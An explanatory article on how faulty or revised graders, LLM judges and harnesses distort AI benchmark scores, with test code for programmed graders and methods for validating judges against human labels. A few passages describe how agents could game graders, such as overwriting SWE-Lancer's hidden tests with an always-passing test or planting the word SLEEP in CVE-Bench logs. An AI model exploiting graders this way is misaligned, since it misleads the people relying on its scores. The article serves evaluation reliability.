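# How to Detect Faults and Changes in the Evaluators of AI Systems

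## How a faulty or changed evaluator moves a score

In an AI evaluation, software gives an AI system a set of tasks, grades its outputs and reports a score, most often the share of tasks that the system passes. Developers use these scores to compare models, to decide whether a new version may replace an old one, and to estimate whether a system has reached a dangerous level of capability. A score depends on both the model under test and the evaluator, which is everything that turns the model's output into a number. Evaluators are software, and many now contain a language model. They have bugs, people revise them, and the language models inside them change. Any of this can move a score by a few points or by thirty, even when the tested model hasn't changed.

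### The parts of an evaluation pipeline

τ-bench is a public benchmark for AI agents, that is, for language models that act by calling software tools in a loop. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited it and describes its workings closely enough to follow one task from start to finish. A task in the benchmark's retail domain states what a customer wants and comes with a reference solution, the sequence of tool calls that would satisfy that customer. A second language model plays the customer and writes to the agent. The agent, which has a policy document and descriptions of its tools to go by, answers the customer and changes entries in the shop's database. At the end a function compares the state of the database with the state that the reference solution would have produced, and looks for certain required strings in the agent's replies. If both checks succeed,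 the run counts as a pass. The software stores the verdict, and the average over all runs is the success rate that goes into a paper or onto a leaderboard.

The harness is the software that runs the model on the tasks, calls the grader and stores the results. The grader gives the verdict. τ-bench uses a programmed grader, which is an ordinary program. Where the answer is free text and no program can recognise a good one, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another system's output. A judge usually works from a rubric, the written criteria for an acceptable output. The oracle is the source of the expected result, such as the reference solution in τ-bench, the answer key of a multiple-choice exam, or the tests in a coding benchmark that run the submitted code and are hidden from the model. The evaluator consists of the grader, the oracle, the rubric, and the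 code that runs the grader and records its results. Chen uses "oracle" for the whole grading function, but the narrower sense helps in locating a fault.

When a fault comes to light, the harness's owner can correct old scores only if the harness kept transcripts, because old runs can't be graded again from verdicts alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls one attempt at a task a trial and uses "transcript" for the trial's complete record, including outputs, tool calls and intermediate results.

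Software engineers worked on the problem of judging correctness long before AI benchmarks existed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. The paper assumes a ground truth that always gives the right answer but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. A test oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Barr and colleagues note that, in general, no oracle is both. Benchmark users tend to forget this. Chen observes that they treat the grading function as the definition of success, so nobody tests it.

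### What grading errors do to a pass rate

A false pass is a wrong output that the grader marks as correct, and a false fail is a correct output that it marks as wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a widely used coding benchmark, reports causes of both. Some tests are so strict that they reject working code, and others are so thin that incomplete fixes pass.

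Two numbers describe how often a grader errs. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. Let p be the true pass rate. The grader passes a fraction of the correct outputs equal to its sensitivity, and it also passes a fraction of the wrong outputs equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

measured pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

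*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this identity for LLM judges from the law of total probability, and it also holds for programmed graders. If a model truly solves 70% of its tasks and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the measured rate is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5%. If the sensitivity then falls to 0.85, perhaps because an update makes the grader reject answers in an unusual format, the measured rate drops to 62.5% even though the model has not changed.

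| Situation | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 69.5% |
| Grader rejects more correct outputs | 70% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 62.5% |
| Model gets worse | 61.8% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 62.5% |
| Model gets worse, grader passes more wrong outputs | 60% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 69.4% |

The middle rows have the same measured rate but opposite explanations, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. The last row is worse because the model has lost ten points but the dashboard shows no change.

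The first grader's score of 69.5% is close to the true 70% only because its errors nearly cancel, so the closeness is no reason to trust it. It rejects 3.5 points of correct work and accepts 3.0 points of wrong work. Lee and colleagues show that the errors cancel exactly when the true rate p is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 67% here. The grader scores models below that rate too high and models above it too low. It would give a model with a true rate of 30% a score of 35.5%, and one with a true rate of 95% a score of about 91%. Every real difference between models is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so it looks smaller in the scores.

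Chen's audit describes a real case with a far worse grader. The function that grades a τ-bench run resets the database to replay the reference solution and never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because the function returns a correct value, which the runner uses immediately. Chen's harness, however, scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution's work instead of the agent's. An agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check. Chen replayed the recorded tool calls against a clean database, and the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction turned 1,244 passes into fails and no fails into passes. If we treat the corrected labels as the truth, the faulty evaluator had a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of about 0.17, and the identity gives the inflated score: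 0.655 × 1 + 0.345 × 0.834 = 94.3%.

### How the order of models can change

If the grader had the same error rates on every model and J were positive, then by the identity the gaps between models' scores would shrink but their order would stay the same. Error rates often differ between models, though. Suppose model A truly solves 70% of the tasks and model B 66%. The grader has specificity 0.90 on both, but it marks only 85% of A's correct answers as correct, against 95% of B's. A then scores 62.5% and B 66.1%, so the better model scores 3.6 points lower. In general, the order of two models flips when the grader's errors raise the weaker model's score relative to the stronger's by more than the true gap between them.

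In Chen's data, the defect inflated the four tested agents' scores by 24.0 to 33.6 points. With the faulty labels, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first at 98.0%, although its lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be statistically meaningful. With the corrected labels, it ranked third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, a gap that chance would not readily explain.

LLM judges can reverse the ranking of two models without any bug. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and those of a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so ordinary error bars would have made the wrong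 conclusion look secure. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, where 0 means that verdicts carry no information about correctness. A statistical correction to the pass rates that assumed equal error rates for both models widened the false gap.

The length of an agent's run may affect how accurately a judge scores it. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of web agents in which the sensitivity of three judges fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of runs to 18–48% on the longest. They did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it does not show that length alone caused the drop. If the pattern holds, an agent that needs long runs to reach its goals loses credit for much of its success.

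### Four causes of a changed score

Suppose a model's score on an evaluation falls from 69.5% last week to 62.5% today. New training or a new system prompt may have lowered p itself. If so, the fall is real, and fixing it means working on the model.

The evaluator may instead have a grader defect, an unintended fault that makes its verdict differ from what its specification requires. The defect changes the error rates but not p. Since nobody meant to change the standard, the remedy is to repair the grader and regrade the affected runs. Judge drift, a change over time in how an LLM judge scores the same outputs, changes the same error rates, but there is no faulty line of code to find.

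Someone may also have revised the rubric or the oracle on purpose. An oracle revision changes the answer key, the hidden tests or the reference solution. Either kind of revision changes what counts as correct, so p before and p after are different quantities, and there is nothing to repair. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that replacing the judge model changed the pass rate of correct outputs by a few points, while changing the content of the rubric's checks changed it by up to 98 points. All the judges and rubric authors were Claude models, so the relative sizes of these effects may differ elsewhere.

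*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a team in educational software that softened its rubrics, chose a judge model for each evaluator, and ran the judge several times on each output, recording a fail only if every run returned a fail. With three independent runs of the weaker grader above (sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.90), this rule raises sensitivity to 0.997, lowers specificity to 0.73, and raises the measured pass rate of the unchanged model from 62.5% to 77.9%. Repeated runs of one judge are hardly independent, so the real shift would be smaller, but in the same direction.

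A revised evaluator therefore needs a new version number. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) sets a formal rule for its testbed that two values are comparable only if they come from the same evaluator version, dataset and fixed settings. Under this rule, even a changed metric library starts a new class of results.

The remaining cause is a change in the harness or its settings, which can alter the model's behaviour as well as the grading. Chen translated one agent's tool descriptions from English into Chinese and left the model and the tasks unchanged. The agent's success rate rose by 9.6 points, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 14.2. The translation had the opposite effect in a second task domain, so the result is better evidence that settings matter than that Chinese improves performance. Hardware may matter too. For that reason, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating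 AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the machines used for its coding results. The centre also checked its setup by reproducing scores that OpenAI had published. After a change of this sort, the owner can restore the old settings or record the new ones as a separate condition, but attributing the difference to the model would be a mistake.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A team that mistakes an evaluator fault for a regression will roll back a model that has not regressed. The rollback will not restore the score, because the same faulty evaluator now scores the old model. The opposite error is to blame the evaluator for a real regression and ship the worse model. Grynets and colleagues prescribe checking the evaluator before the system, but a team that comes to suspect the evaluator still needs to check the system.

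Confusing a defect with a revision causes further problems. If the team treats a bug as a revision and gives it a new version number, the bug becomes the standard. Undoing a deliberate revision because it was mistaken for a bug brings back the errors that the revision removed.

A rise in score deserves as much suspicion as a fall. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model had started adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. These clauses happened to keep it from running into a bug in the harness, and when Buleandra fixed the bug, much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared. The gap between the two models' scores had come largely from how often each ran into the bug.

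Evaluator errors matter most when a score feeds a safety decision. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that tracking coding capability is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI concedes that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. False fails are the more dangerous error here because they make a capable model look weak. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards once a model solves 65% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that truly solves 70% would score 69.5% under the first grader in the table and trigger the rule. Under the second grader, it would score 62.5% and be released without the safeguards.

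## Testing a programmed grader before use

A team can test a programmed grader like any other program before using it to score models. Chen wrote eight checks for the grader of τ-bench. Five concern the state that grading leaves behind, and the other three give the grader runs for which the tester already knows the correct verdict.

τ-bench has two domains, a shop and an airline. When an agent's session with a customer ends, the grader takes a hash of the database, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. It then resets the database, runs the tool calls of the reference solution, takes a second hash and compares the two. To work out the expected state, the grader has to write to the same database that it is grading, and that gives it many ways to go wrong.

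To use Chen's suite on a benchmark, a tester must be able to create a fresh environment for a task, compute a signature of the state under grading, call the grader, and name the class that contains the grader's code so that a faulty version can replace it. In Python, the first three operations might be `fresh(task)`, `signature(env)` and `grade(env)`. Suppose also that `play(env, calls)` runs a list of tool calls and `say(env, text)` sends the customer a message, and that both return the environment. Let `wrong_calls` be any series of calls that does not solve the task. Each check then fits in a few lines.

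### Five checks on the state

Grading must not change what it grades.

```python
def test_grading_changes_nothing():
    env = play(fresh(task), wrong_calls)
    before = signature(env)
    grade(env)
    assert signature(env) == before
```

This test catches a grader that writes to the database and does not clean up. It has to use a run in which the agent got the task wrong. If the agent had followed the reference solution exactly, the two signatures would match even when the grader had overwritten the agent's work with its own, and the test would pass a faulty grader.

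Two calls on the same environment must return the same verdict and leave the same state.

```python
def test_repeat_calls_agree():
    env = play(fresh(task), wrong_calls)
    first = (grade(env), signature(env))
    second = (grade(env), signature(env))
    assert first == second
```

Running a grader twice on the same submission can reveal whether the first run changes what the second one reads, or whether the verdict depends on chance or the time. The check also works on a finished set of results. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, regraded all 1,210 submissions and got the same verdict for each. This is good evidence that the grading isn't random, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because a grader with a fixed error would repeat it.

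The verdict on a run must not depend on which runs the grader scored earlier.

```python
def test_order_does_not_matter():
    forwards = grade_in_new_process([right_run, wrong_run])
    backwards = grade_in_new_process([wrong_run, right_run])
    assert forwards == backwards[::-1]
```

When a grader's verdicts depend on the order in which it grades runs, the cause is usually a cache. Suppose the grader stores its verdict under the task's name and looks it up the next time that task appears. If it grades a correct run and then an incorrect run of the same task, it passes both, and in the opposite order it fails both. Each order needs to be tested in its own process, because otherwise the grader would reuse the verdicts cached during the first test and the two tests would agree.

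If the grader hits an error halfway through, it must put the state back and let the error through to its caller.

```python
def test_error_leaves_state_intact():
    env = play(fresh(task), wrong_calls)
    before = signature(env)
    sabotage_replay(env, ReplayError)  # one reference call now raises an error
    with pytest.raises(ReplayError):
        grade(env)
    assert signature(env) == before
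```

Programmers often put clean-up code at the end of a function, where an earlier error skips it. The fault stays hidden as long as every reference solution runs without error. If a tool times out during a replay, whatever reads the environment next finds a half-replayed reference solution.

The last of the five covers the path that real runs take. τ-bench calls its grader automatically when a session ends, so a tester must also check that the closing step has not changed the environment's state from what the agent left, and has added only the closing action to the action log.

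```python
def test_final_state_survives():
    env = play(fresh(task), wrong_calls)
    before, n = signature(env), len(env.actions)
    end_session(env)
    assert signature(env) == before
    assert len(env.actions) == n + 1
```

The second assertion is there because a grader that replays a reference solution can write its own tool calls into the agent's record.

### Three runs with known answers

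A grader that passes every run can still satisfy nearly all of the checks on state, so the tester also needs runs whose correct verdict is known. The first of these should come from an agent that does nothing and an agent that says the right words without doing the work.

```python
def test_doing_nothing_fails():
    idle = fresh(write_task)
    talker = say(fresh(write_task), write_task.required_text)
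    for env in (idle, talker):
        end_session(env)
        assert not grade(env)
```

The idle agent exposes a grader that passes everything, and the talker exposes one that ignores the database. `grade` should be the same call the harness makes in production after the session has ended, since a grader may work correctly when called directly but fail in production.

The task must require a change to the database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returns immediately on all of τ-bench and found that it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The grader followed its specification, but on these tasks it gives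 the same pass to an agent that does nothing as to one that refuses for the right reason. As a result, the do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which printed the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few further tasks only required some string from the database to appear in the reply. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents next to the real ones, so that readers can see what an agent can score without solving the tasks.

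Besides an idle agent, a tester can use a negative control that tries to fool the grader. CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit web vulnerabilities, credited a database attack whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database log. An agent could put the word anywhere in a query, whether or not the command ran, and Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent that replaced them with a test that always passes scored 100%. A tester finds such faults by writing down the easiest way to produce the evidence that the grader looks for, and then submitting that evidence.

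In the other direction, the reference solution must pass.

```python
def test_reference_solution_passes():
    env = play(fresh(task), task.reference_calls)
    say(env, task.required_text)
    end_session(env)
    assert grade(env)
```

Running reference solutions through the grader catches graders that are too strict and environments that no longer work. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, graded some tasks by looking for particular elements on live websites. The websites changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and made one agent's measured performance 28 points too low. Running stored solutions on a schedule would have revealed this as soon as the pages changed. The test can't detect a wrong answer key, because a reference solution with the same error also passes. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in grading or specification for 24 of τ-bench's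 50 airline tasks, and some of these faults are incorrect keys.

Finally, an answer that differs from the key only in an acceptable way must pass.

```python
def test_accepted_variant_passes():
    env = play(fresh(refund_task), refund_task.reference_calls)
    say(env, "Your refund is $1,054.")  # the key has "1054"
    end_session(env)
    assert grade(env)
```

A grader that compares raw strings fails this test when two versions of the same answer differ only by a comma. The tester has to supply the variants. The best source is stored outputs from several models, which will contain formats the team would not have thought of.

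### Breaking the grader on purpose

Eight passing tests may mean that the grader is sound or that the tests are weak. To find out which, software engineers put a known fault into the program, run the tests and see whether any fail. This technique, called fault injection or, more often, mutation testing, dates back to the 1970s. A faulty copy of the program is called a mutant.

Chen injected seven classes of fault into the grader, in 21 variants, and ran the suite on τ-bench's retail and airline domains and a small synthetic domain written for the purpose. This gave 63 combinations of variant and domain. No test can detect a fault that does not change the grader's behaviour, so Chen compared each faulty grader with the original and found that 57 combinations behaved differently. The suite detected 54 of these and raised no alarm on the correct grader. Across all 63 combinations, including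 the six where the comparison found no difference, it detected 56.

| Injected fault | Separable combinations | Checks that fired | Check that no other could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the state and never restores it | 9 | Changes nothing, repeat calls, error, final state, do-nothing, reference solution | Do-nothing |
| Restores the state only if no error occurs | 9 | Changes nothing, repeat calls, error, final state, reference solution, accepted variant | Error |
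| Forgets to restore the log of actions | 9 | Changes nothing, repeat calls, error, final state | None |
| Lets earlier runs affect the verdict | 9 | Order | Order |
| Passes everything | 9 | Do-nothing | Do-nothing |
| Ignores the database | 7 | Do-nothing | Do-nothing |
| Compares text without normalising it | 5 | Accepted variant | Accepted variant |

Four of the eight checks were redundant, because other checks caught everything they did. Two of these four, the repeat-call and final-state checks, are still the ones Chen recommends adding to continuous integration, the automatic tests that run whenever the code changes. Neither check needs a model call, a human or a known answer, so a team can run them on every task in the benchmark at almost no cost.

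All three misses were the same variant, once on each target: a grader that catches an exception raised inside itself and carries on. No exception reached the error check, so it recorded the case as "not applicable". A test that deliberately triggers an error and checks that the exception is raised, for example with `pytest.raises`, should fail on this grader. It also helps to report the number of inapplicable results. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested the tools of several agent benchmarks against their documentation and kept every rule they could not test in the denominator. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that was 96 of 180 rules.

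Chen built all the faults and the checks, so the figure of 54 of 57 describes this collection of faults and does not estimate the chance of catching an unknown one. The retail and airline domains also share their scoring code, which further weakens the evidence because they are closer to one target than to two.

The choice of faults can affect how reliable a grader appears. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) first audited its verifier with conspicuous faults, which the verifier rejected. The paper warns that such controls can overstate reliability, and it adds five families of harder ones. In a further audit of 1,200 cases, the verifier's verdict differed from the expected one in 9.

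### Breaking the submissions

Testers can also inject faults into the outputs that a grader receives. They damage correct solutions and check whether the grader still passes them. This gives an estimate of the grader's specificity, whereas Chen's experiment measured the tests used to check the grader. The estimate holds only for the injected errors, which may differ from the errors that models make.

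In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested the grader for KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The grader feeds random numbers to the submitted kernel and to a reference implementation and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance. Du and colleagues generated 10,303 faulty kernels by rule, for instance by swapping a plus for a minus or deleting a check at the edge of an array. They kept only the faults for which they had a witness, a valid input on which the faulty kernel gives a wrong result, because some faults don't affect the output, and counting those would make every grader look worse without showing how to improve it. The official grader missed 16.9% of the remaining 7,384 faults.

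The grader's miss rate varied widely around the average. It missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, 27.8% of the synchronisation faults (where parallel threads fail to wait for one another) and 78.6% of the precision faults. A tester who had only swapped pluses and minuses would have overestimated how well the grader catches other faults.

One KernelBench problem explains the worst figure. It applies softmax, a function that turns numbers into proportions that sum to one, to 393,216 elements. The average correct output is about 0.0000025, but the grader tolerates an error of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. The grader misses other faults because the inputs all lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero. A kernel that omits it still gives correct outputs on these inputs, and running more random trials doesn't reveal the fault.

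Making a test harsher to catch more faults can also make it reject correct work. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. With large inputs of mixed sign, the difference can exceed the test's tolerance. When Du and colleagues reconstructed a published recipe for tougher inputs, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They had made a similar mistake early on by guessing the size of another protocol's inputs. Any new test should therefore be run on known-good solutions before it is used on a model's submissions, and any input that makes a correct solution fail should be removed.

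Testing with injected faults also shows how much each part of a repair improves detection. KernelBench-Verified, a hardened version of the benchmark, added four hidden kinds of input and a tighter tolerance, which together raised detection by 8.5 points. The tolerance contributed 4.5 points and the four kinds of input together contributed 4.0. Du and colleagues detected more faults with only two inputs per problem, chosen by which faults each input exposed. These inputs detected 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults not used in the selection. The official five random inputs detect 83.1%.

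The gap may be even wider on real submissions. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write additional test cases for KernelBench, verified them by hand, and ran them on kernels that an earlier project had generated. They found that the share of correct kernels had been overstated by about 31 percentage points.

### The database that the grader did not restore

The τ-bench fault that inflated Chen's scores belongs in the first row of the table. For example, an agent might say goodbye without using the database on a task that requires a change to it. When the session ends, the two hashes differ and the grader correctly returns a fail, but it leaves the reference solution's changes in the database.

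τ-bench's own runner, which the fault does not affect, would have recorded that fail. Chen's harness graded the run again, found a database in exactly the required state and recorded a pass. Chen calls this an integration failure and divides the blame: the unsafe side effect is in τ-bench, and the second reading was the harness's own. The benchmark's documentation said nothing about who may read the environment and when, so neither piece of code broke an explicit rule.

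Chen replayed the stored tool calls to recover the true scores. Running the agents again would not have worked, because the model provider offered no fixed random seed or permanent model versions, and the new runs would have differed from the originals. Two comparisons support the replay. In 137 runs, the agent had hit the step limit, so the faulty path never ran and the original verdicts were right. The replay reproduced all 137 verdicts. The replayed tools also returned text identical to that of the original runs in all 33,402 cases.

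The replay cut the number of runs that passed the database check from 4,194 to 2,883, which accounts for the fall in the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Of the 30 tasks, 29 lost at least one pass, the median task lost 19.1 points, and nine tasks lost more than 40. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drops from first place to third in the corrected ranking. Qwen3.7-Plus now leads at 73.1%, but the gap between it and Qwen3.8-Max, at 71.9%, is well within the margin of error. All four agents ran through one provider on the same 30 tasks.

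Chen found the fault during an earlier study and designed the injection experiment afterwards, so the suite did not discover it on its own. When Chen restored the old code, the final-state check failed on every sampled task in both domains. The repeat-call check would also have caught the fault, because the first call returns a fail and the second reads the reference solution's database and returns a pass.

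The repair is short. The grader, or a wrapper around it, saves the state before grading and restores it whatever happens.

```python
def safe_grade(env):
    saved = copy.deepcopy((env.database, env.actions))
    try:
        return grade(env)
    finally:
        env.database, env.actions = saved
```

Python runs the `finally` block after a normal return or an error, so the wrapper also works if the reference replay crashes. Grading a separate copy of the environment would work equally well.

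### Tools and environments beneath the grader

All eight checks rely on the benchmark's tools doing what they report. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 34 tools that change data in four benchmarks. They recorded the state before and after calling each tool and compared the change with the tool's documentation. They confirmed seven defects in tools. In τ²-bench, for example, the documentation of a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line requires the line to be active, but the code that enforces this is commented out. The tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. No reference solution in the benchmark adds data to a suspended line, so a test that replays reference solutions would not detect this defect.

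In MedAgentBench, a simulated system of patient records, the software replies that a request "executed successfully" when an agent submits a change, but no record changes. The benchmark's paper documents this deliberate simplification, but the agent is not told about it, and the grader accepts the reply as evidence. Known-answer controls would probably miss this, because an idle agent would fail and the reference solution would pass. Testing the tool itself reveals that the records don't change.

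```python
def test_reported_write_happens():
    env = fresh(task)
    before = signature(env)
    reply = call_tool(env, valid_write)
    assert reports_success(reply)
    assert signature(env) != before
```

A similar test should compare the state after a reset with the initial state, because leftover data would spoil every other check. Bellibatlu and colleagues include such a rule, although so far it has fired only on faults they injected. Their checker missed most of the injected faults. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, a rule covered the fault but none of the test calls exposed it, so a checker needs inputs that reach the faulty code as well as good rules.

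Some benchmarks don't allow this kind of testing. Chen tried the eight checks on AppWorld, a second benchmark with independently written code, and could not complete them. The reference-solution check needs a correct final state to compare against, and AppWorld constructs one only inside its own run loop, where outside programs can't access it. Three of the 21 held-out tasks seemed usable at first, but only because of an error in reconstructing the state. Chen reports no detection rate for AppWorld, so the evidence for the method comes from τ-bench's grader and the synthetic domain.

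Developers can build support for such tests into a benchmark. *τ²-Bench* (2025) includes a mock domain for unit tests, where developers can check the core functions apart from any real task. It also checks the database, the agent's actions and what the agent told the customer separately, so a failed control shows which part of the grader needs repair.

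## Checking an LLM judge against human labels

No program can compute the correct verdict on a free-text answer, so people have to label a sample of outputs to test an LLM judge. The team then compares the judge's verdicts with the human labels.

### Building the labelled set

The sample should be mostly random and come from the outputs that the judge will grade in practice, with the same tasks and models. A random sample often contains few borderline cases, such as an answer that reaches the right conclusion from a false premise, or one that is correct but leaves out a warning. Judges are likely to err on these, so an extra batch of them is worth adding, but the overall error rates must exclude that batch. If 10% of correct outputs are borderline, and the judge passes 90% of the clear ones and 60% of the borderline ones, its sensitivity in use is 0.87. A sample in which half of the correct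 outputs are borderline would put it at 0.75.

The judge's verdicts are a poor basis for choosing which outputs to label, because a team that reviews only the outputs its judge failed will find false fails but miss false passes.

The labellers must know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer that reads well. At least two of them should label each output, working independently and without seeing the judge's verdicts. Besides applying the rubric, they should record whether they would accept the answer as a whole, because the rubric may not cover every serious error.

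The team then splits the labelled outputs into a tuning part and a test part. It runs the judge on the tuning part, reads the disagreements, edits the judge's prompt and tries again. Every edit fits the prompt more closely to those outputs, so agreement on them overstates how well the judge will do on new ones. The team should run the judge on the test part only after the prompt is final. If it edits the prompt again after that, it needs newly labelled outputs for the next test. All answers to the same question should go into the same part, or the team will be testing the prompt on questions it used for tuning.

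The size of the labeled set depends on how precisely the team needs to know the judge's error rates. With 50 correct outputs, a measured sensitivity of 0.85 has a 95% margin of about 10 percentage points either way, and with 200 the margin is about 5. Random samples often contain too few wrong outputs to measure specificity precisely. If a model is right 95% of the time, 200 random labels include only about ten wrong outputs, and a specificity of 0.90 means the judge marked one of them as correct.

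### Sensitivity, specificity and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the test part has 200 outputs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| People say wrong | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 119/140 = 0.85 and the specificity is 54/60 = 0.90. The judge agrees with people on 173 of the 200 outputs, or 86.5%, but a judge that passed every output would still agree on 70%.

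Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here people pass 70% and the judge passes 62.5%, so chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.625 + 0.30 × 0.375 = 0.55. Kappa is (0.865 − 0.55) / 0.45 = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

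The correction for chance agreement can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on what share of the outputs are correct. If the judge in the table kept the same sensitivity and specificity but graded a model that was right 95% of the time, raw agreement would barely change, at 85%, but kappa would fall to 0.33. When one label is very rare, kappa can fall to around zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation. On two other kinds, which agents seldom committed, its kappa was slightly below zero, because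 a few disagreements about rare cases outweighed many easy agreements.

For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately unbalanced validation sets. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives that are less affected by skewed labels, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. It can be too high. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passed everything would score 0.90 despite having zero specificity, so a report should always give sensitivity and specificity with the counts behind them. Like those two measures, Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) doesn't depend on the share of correct outputs, which is why Fiedler favours it for choosing judges.

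A judge that applies several criteria needs a separate agreement figure for each. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A published average is therefore weak evidence about a new judge on a new criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. That gives a rough idea of what other teams have achieved, but a team still needs its own labels to check its judge.

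### Severity, and why correlation misses it

Many judges give a number instead of a pass or fail, and developers often validate them by correlating their scores with human scores. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so subtracting a constant from one set does not change it. Suppose people score five essays 400, 500, 600, 700 and 800, and a judge gives each essay 150 points less. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 600, people pass three essays and the judge passes one. In educational testing, a rater's consistent harshness or leniency is called severity.

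*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the severity of twelve LLM judges from four providers. All twelve scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked each essay independently. The twelfth did not because its provider cut off access between the two rounds. Each judge scored each essay it was given three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data. The evidence for that order is Sunkavalli's own version history, because the upload to a public repository came after the data collection.

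On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, and the harshest judge's correlation was slightly higher than the most lenient one's. Anyone choosing a judge by correlation would therefore have missed the 219-point gap between these two.

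The Portuguese reference scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their markers, so it is unclear how harsh the judges were compared with trained examiners. This doesn't affect the measurement of how much the judges differed from each other. The English essays allow a firmer comparison with people because they had two trained markers, whose average severity differed by about 1% of the score range. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15 to 33%. Part of that difference arises because the extremes of eleven judges usually lie further apart than two people do, but on a matched measure of spread, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers.

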